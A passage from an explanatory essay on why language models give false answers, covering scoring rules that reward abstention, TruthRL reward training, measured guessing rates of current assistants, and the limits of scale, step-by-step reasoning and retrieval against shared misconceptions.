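Scientist AI changes both the data and the objective. A smaller change is to leave pretraining as it is and reward true answers afterwards. Whether this reduces falsehoods depends on the reward for answering "I don't know".

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, while one that declines to answer gains nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that under such grading, declining is never the model's best response, however unlikely its best guess is to be correct. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

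They propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before answering. If that threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability q of being correct then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. (For t = 0.75 it is 3, though the paper prints 2.)

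| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −8.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Grading answers only as right or wrong can hide large differences in how often models answer wrongly. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Kalai and colleagues point out that the older model has the higher accuracy. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 9, and declining scored 0, the older model would average −6.51 points per question and the newer one −2.12. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0, which is higher than both.

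If a perfect minimizer of log loss were given this scoring rule, and treated the share of pages that give an answer as the chance that it is correct, it would decline to name Anna's birthday. On the brain question it would decline at t = 0.9, but at t = 0.5 it would give the false answer, because 60% of pages do. If 95% of pages repeated some other myth, it would state that myth even at t = 0.9, where its expected score would be half a point and its actual score would be minus nine. A rule for declining therefore removes guesses but not misconceptions that nearly everyone shares.

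Training with the rule could remove the misconception, because someone has to decide which answers are correct. If their answer key lists "we use all of our brains" as correct, the model loses points for repeating the myth until it stops. The key then supplies information about the truth that the frequency of an answer on the web does not. If the key contains the myth, the same training makes the model state it more reliably. Reward training therefore changes both the objective and the data, so its success doesn't show which of the two was at fault.

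A model trained this way would no longer minimize log loss on web text. This is consistent with GPT-4's results, since reinforcement learning made it less calibrated on exam questions and more truthful on TruthfulQA, but its training did not test the rule.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. The model responds to each question several times, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. If the model declines once and answers wrongly once, the average is −0.5, so training makes declining more likely. If it declines once and answers correctly once, the average is 0.5, so training makes declining less likely.

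For comparison, they tried a reward of −1 for both declining and answering wrongly. When no response in the group was correct, every response scored the same, so the model learned nothing from that question. The model soon almost stopped declining to answer.

They trained Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without passages from a search. The table gives percentages on CRAG's test questions.

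| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with search | Wrong, with search | Declined, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Log loss on correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 |
| Reward that treats declining as wrong | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

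The second row is the most relevant to log loss. All the training answers were correct, yet without search the model's wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, and its correct ones fell. Wei and colleagues think that training a model on answers it hasn't learned teaches it to give answers it hasn't learned. The theorem about birthdays predicts something similar, since a model that imitates people who always know the answer will give an answer whether or not it has learned the right one.

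Without search, TruthRL did not increase the model's knowledge. The trained model got slightly fewer questions right than the original, but it made far fewer errors because it declined to answer 45% of the time. With search, the trained model got more questions right and made fewer errors, so the training also helped it use the retrieved passages.

The model declined selectively. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined to answer 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while some of the other trained versions got nearly all of them wrong. After training on CRAG alone, it also made fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions. It answered 84.6% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 83.0% for the original model.

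By contrast, when Wei and colleagues used log loss to train a model to write "I don't know" on questions beyond its knowledge, the model declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems. It had not learned to limit that response to questions it couldn't answer.

The score for declining to answer also matters. When Wei and colleagues set it to −0.5 points, the error rate on CRAG with search rose from 19.4% to 26.9%. When they set it to 0.5, the error rate fell to 15.8%, but the model declined a third of the questions. A developer who cares only about truthfulness would choose the second setting and accept fewer informative answers.

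Other language models graded the answers. TruthRL's error rate was between 18.2% and 20.2% with each of three graders, so the results are not due to one lenient grader. But CRAG's questions cover facts that models may not know rather than facts that most people get wrong, so the experiment provides much more evidence about guessing than about imitative falsehoods.

### How often current assistants guess

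Assistants still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm reported that this rate on its AA-Omniscience test was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*).

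On SimpleQA, the same calculation gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. TruthRL lowered the figure from 85% to 45% for the Llama model with search. These figures shouldn't be ranked with those from Artificial Analysis because the tests differ in difficulty.

A lower rate of guessing doesn't always mean fewer false answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest gives false answers to 5% of all questions. One that answers 50% correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest gives false answers to 5.5%.

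The range that Artificial Analysis reports, from 4% to 59%, is hard to attribute to log loss. Such assistants usually start out by learning to predict text, and a lower loss doesn't by itself train a model to decline to answer. Differences in post-training are a more likely explanation, though the firm's figures can't confirm it. The figures do show that a current assistant need not guess often.

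Declining to answer doesn't require a very large model either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question asked in Māori. A small model with no ability in the language can simply decline, while a model with some ability has the harder task of estimating how likely its answer is to be correct.

### More text and larger models

Training a larger model on more text brings it closer to the perfect minimizer. The added text can supply missing facts and lower the singleton rate, and the larger model can store more of what the text contains. These changes should therefore reduce wrong birthdays, invented references and mistakes caused by modeling the language poorly.

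The perfect minimizer already has these advantages, so they can't change what it does. If developers add more text with the same mixture of claims, 60% of pages still give the false answer about the brain. If they add more accurate text, that share falls, but only because they have changed the data distribution.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model with problems it can solve in stages but not all at once, such as the multiplications and letter counts described earlier.

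For a perfect minimizer, this kind of help is unnecessary, and on a misconception it makes no difference. If the model samples some steps and then an answer, the chance of each answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | steps, question) P(steps | question)

summed over all the steps that could come first. The right-hand side is just another way of writing the left. If 60% of the people who reason about the brain question in writing arrive at ten per cent, so will 60% of the model's samples. Asking for steps can still help by selecting a different group of writers, if people who show their reasoning are more often right.

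Taking the most common of many sampled answers has a similar limit. Wei and colleagues found that this reduced errors in the original Llama model, presumably because the model's guesses varied more than its correct answers did. But a perfect minimizer's most common answer to the brain question would be the false one, and more samples would only make this more certain.

Models trained with rewards for correct answers may reason better than the average writer. This training does more than fit a model more closely to web text, and it again depends on someone knowing which answers are correct. It is well suited to problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, but less suited to questions about superstitions.

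### Retrieval

With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. This can supply a birthday that appears on only one page, even if the model never learned it. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Wei and colleagues found that search raised the original Llama model's correct answers from 40.1% to 48.8%, but lowered wrong answers only from 44.5% to 43.5%. The main change was that the model declined to answer half as often. Averaged over four sets of questions, its error rate rose slightly with search alone, from 53.1% to 54.1%, but fell to 18.8% when search was combined with TruthRL.

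On common misconceptions, the accuracy of retrieval depends on the collection it searches. Suppose that 60% of the pages a search can return give the false answer about the brain and the rest give the true one. A model that reads three of them, chosen independently, and repeats the majority answer will be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% if it reads only one. If the search covers only reference works, 10% of which give the false answer, a model using the same method will be wrong 3% of the time.

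The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found a similar difference between searching and having good sources. Models relying on their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each type of verdict equal weight. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average and lowered some scores. Web search helped more, but not consistently. Evidence that people had selected in advance could also improve the results.
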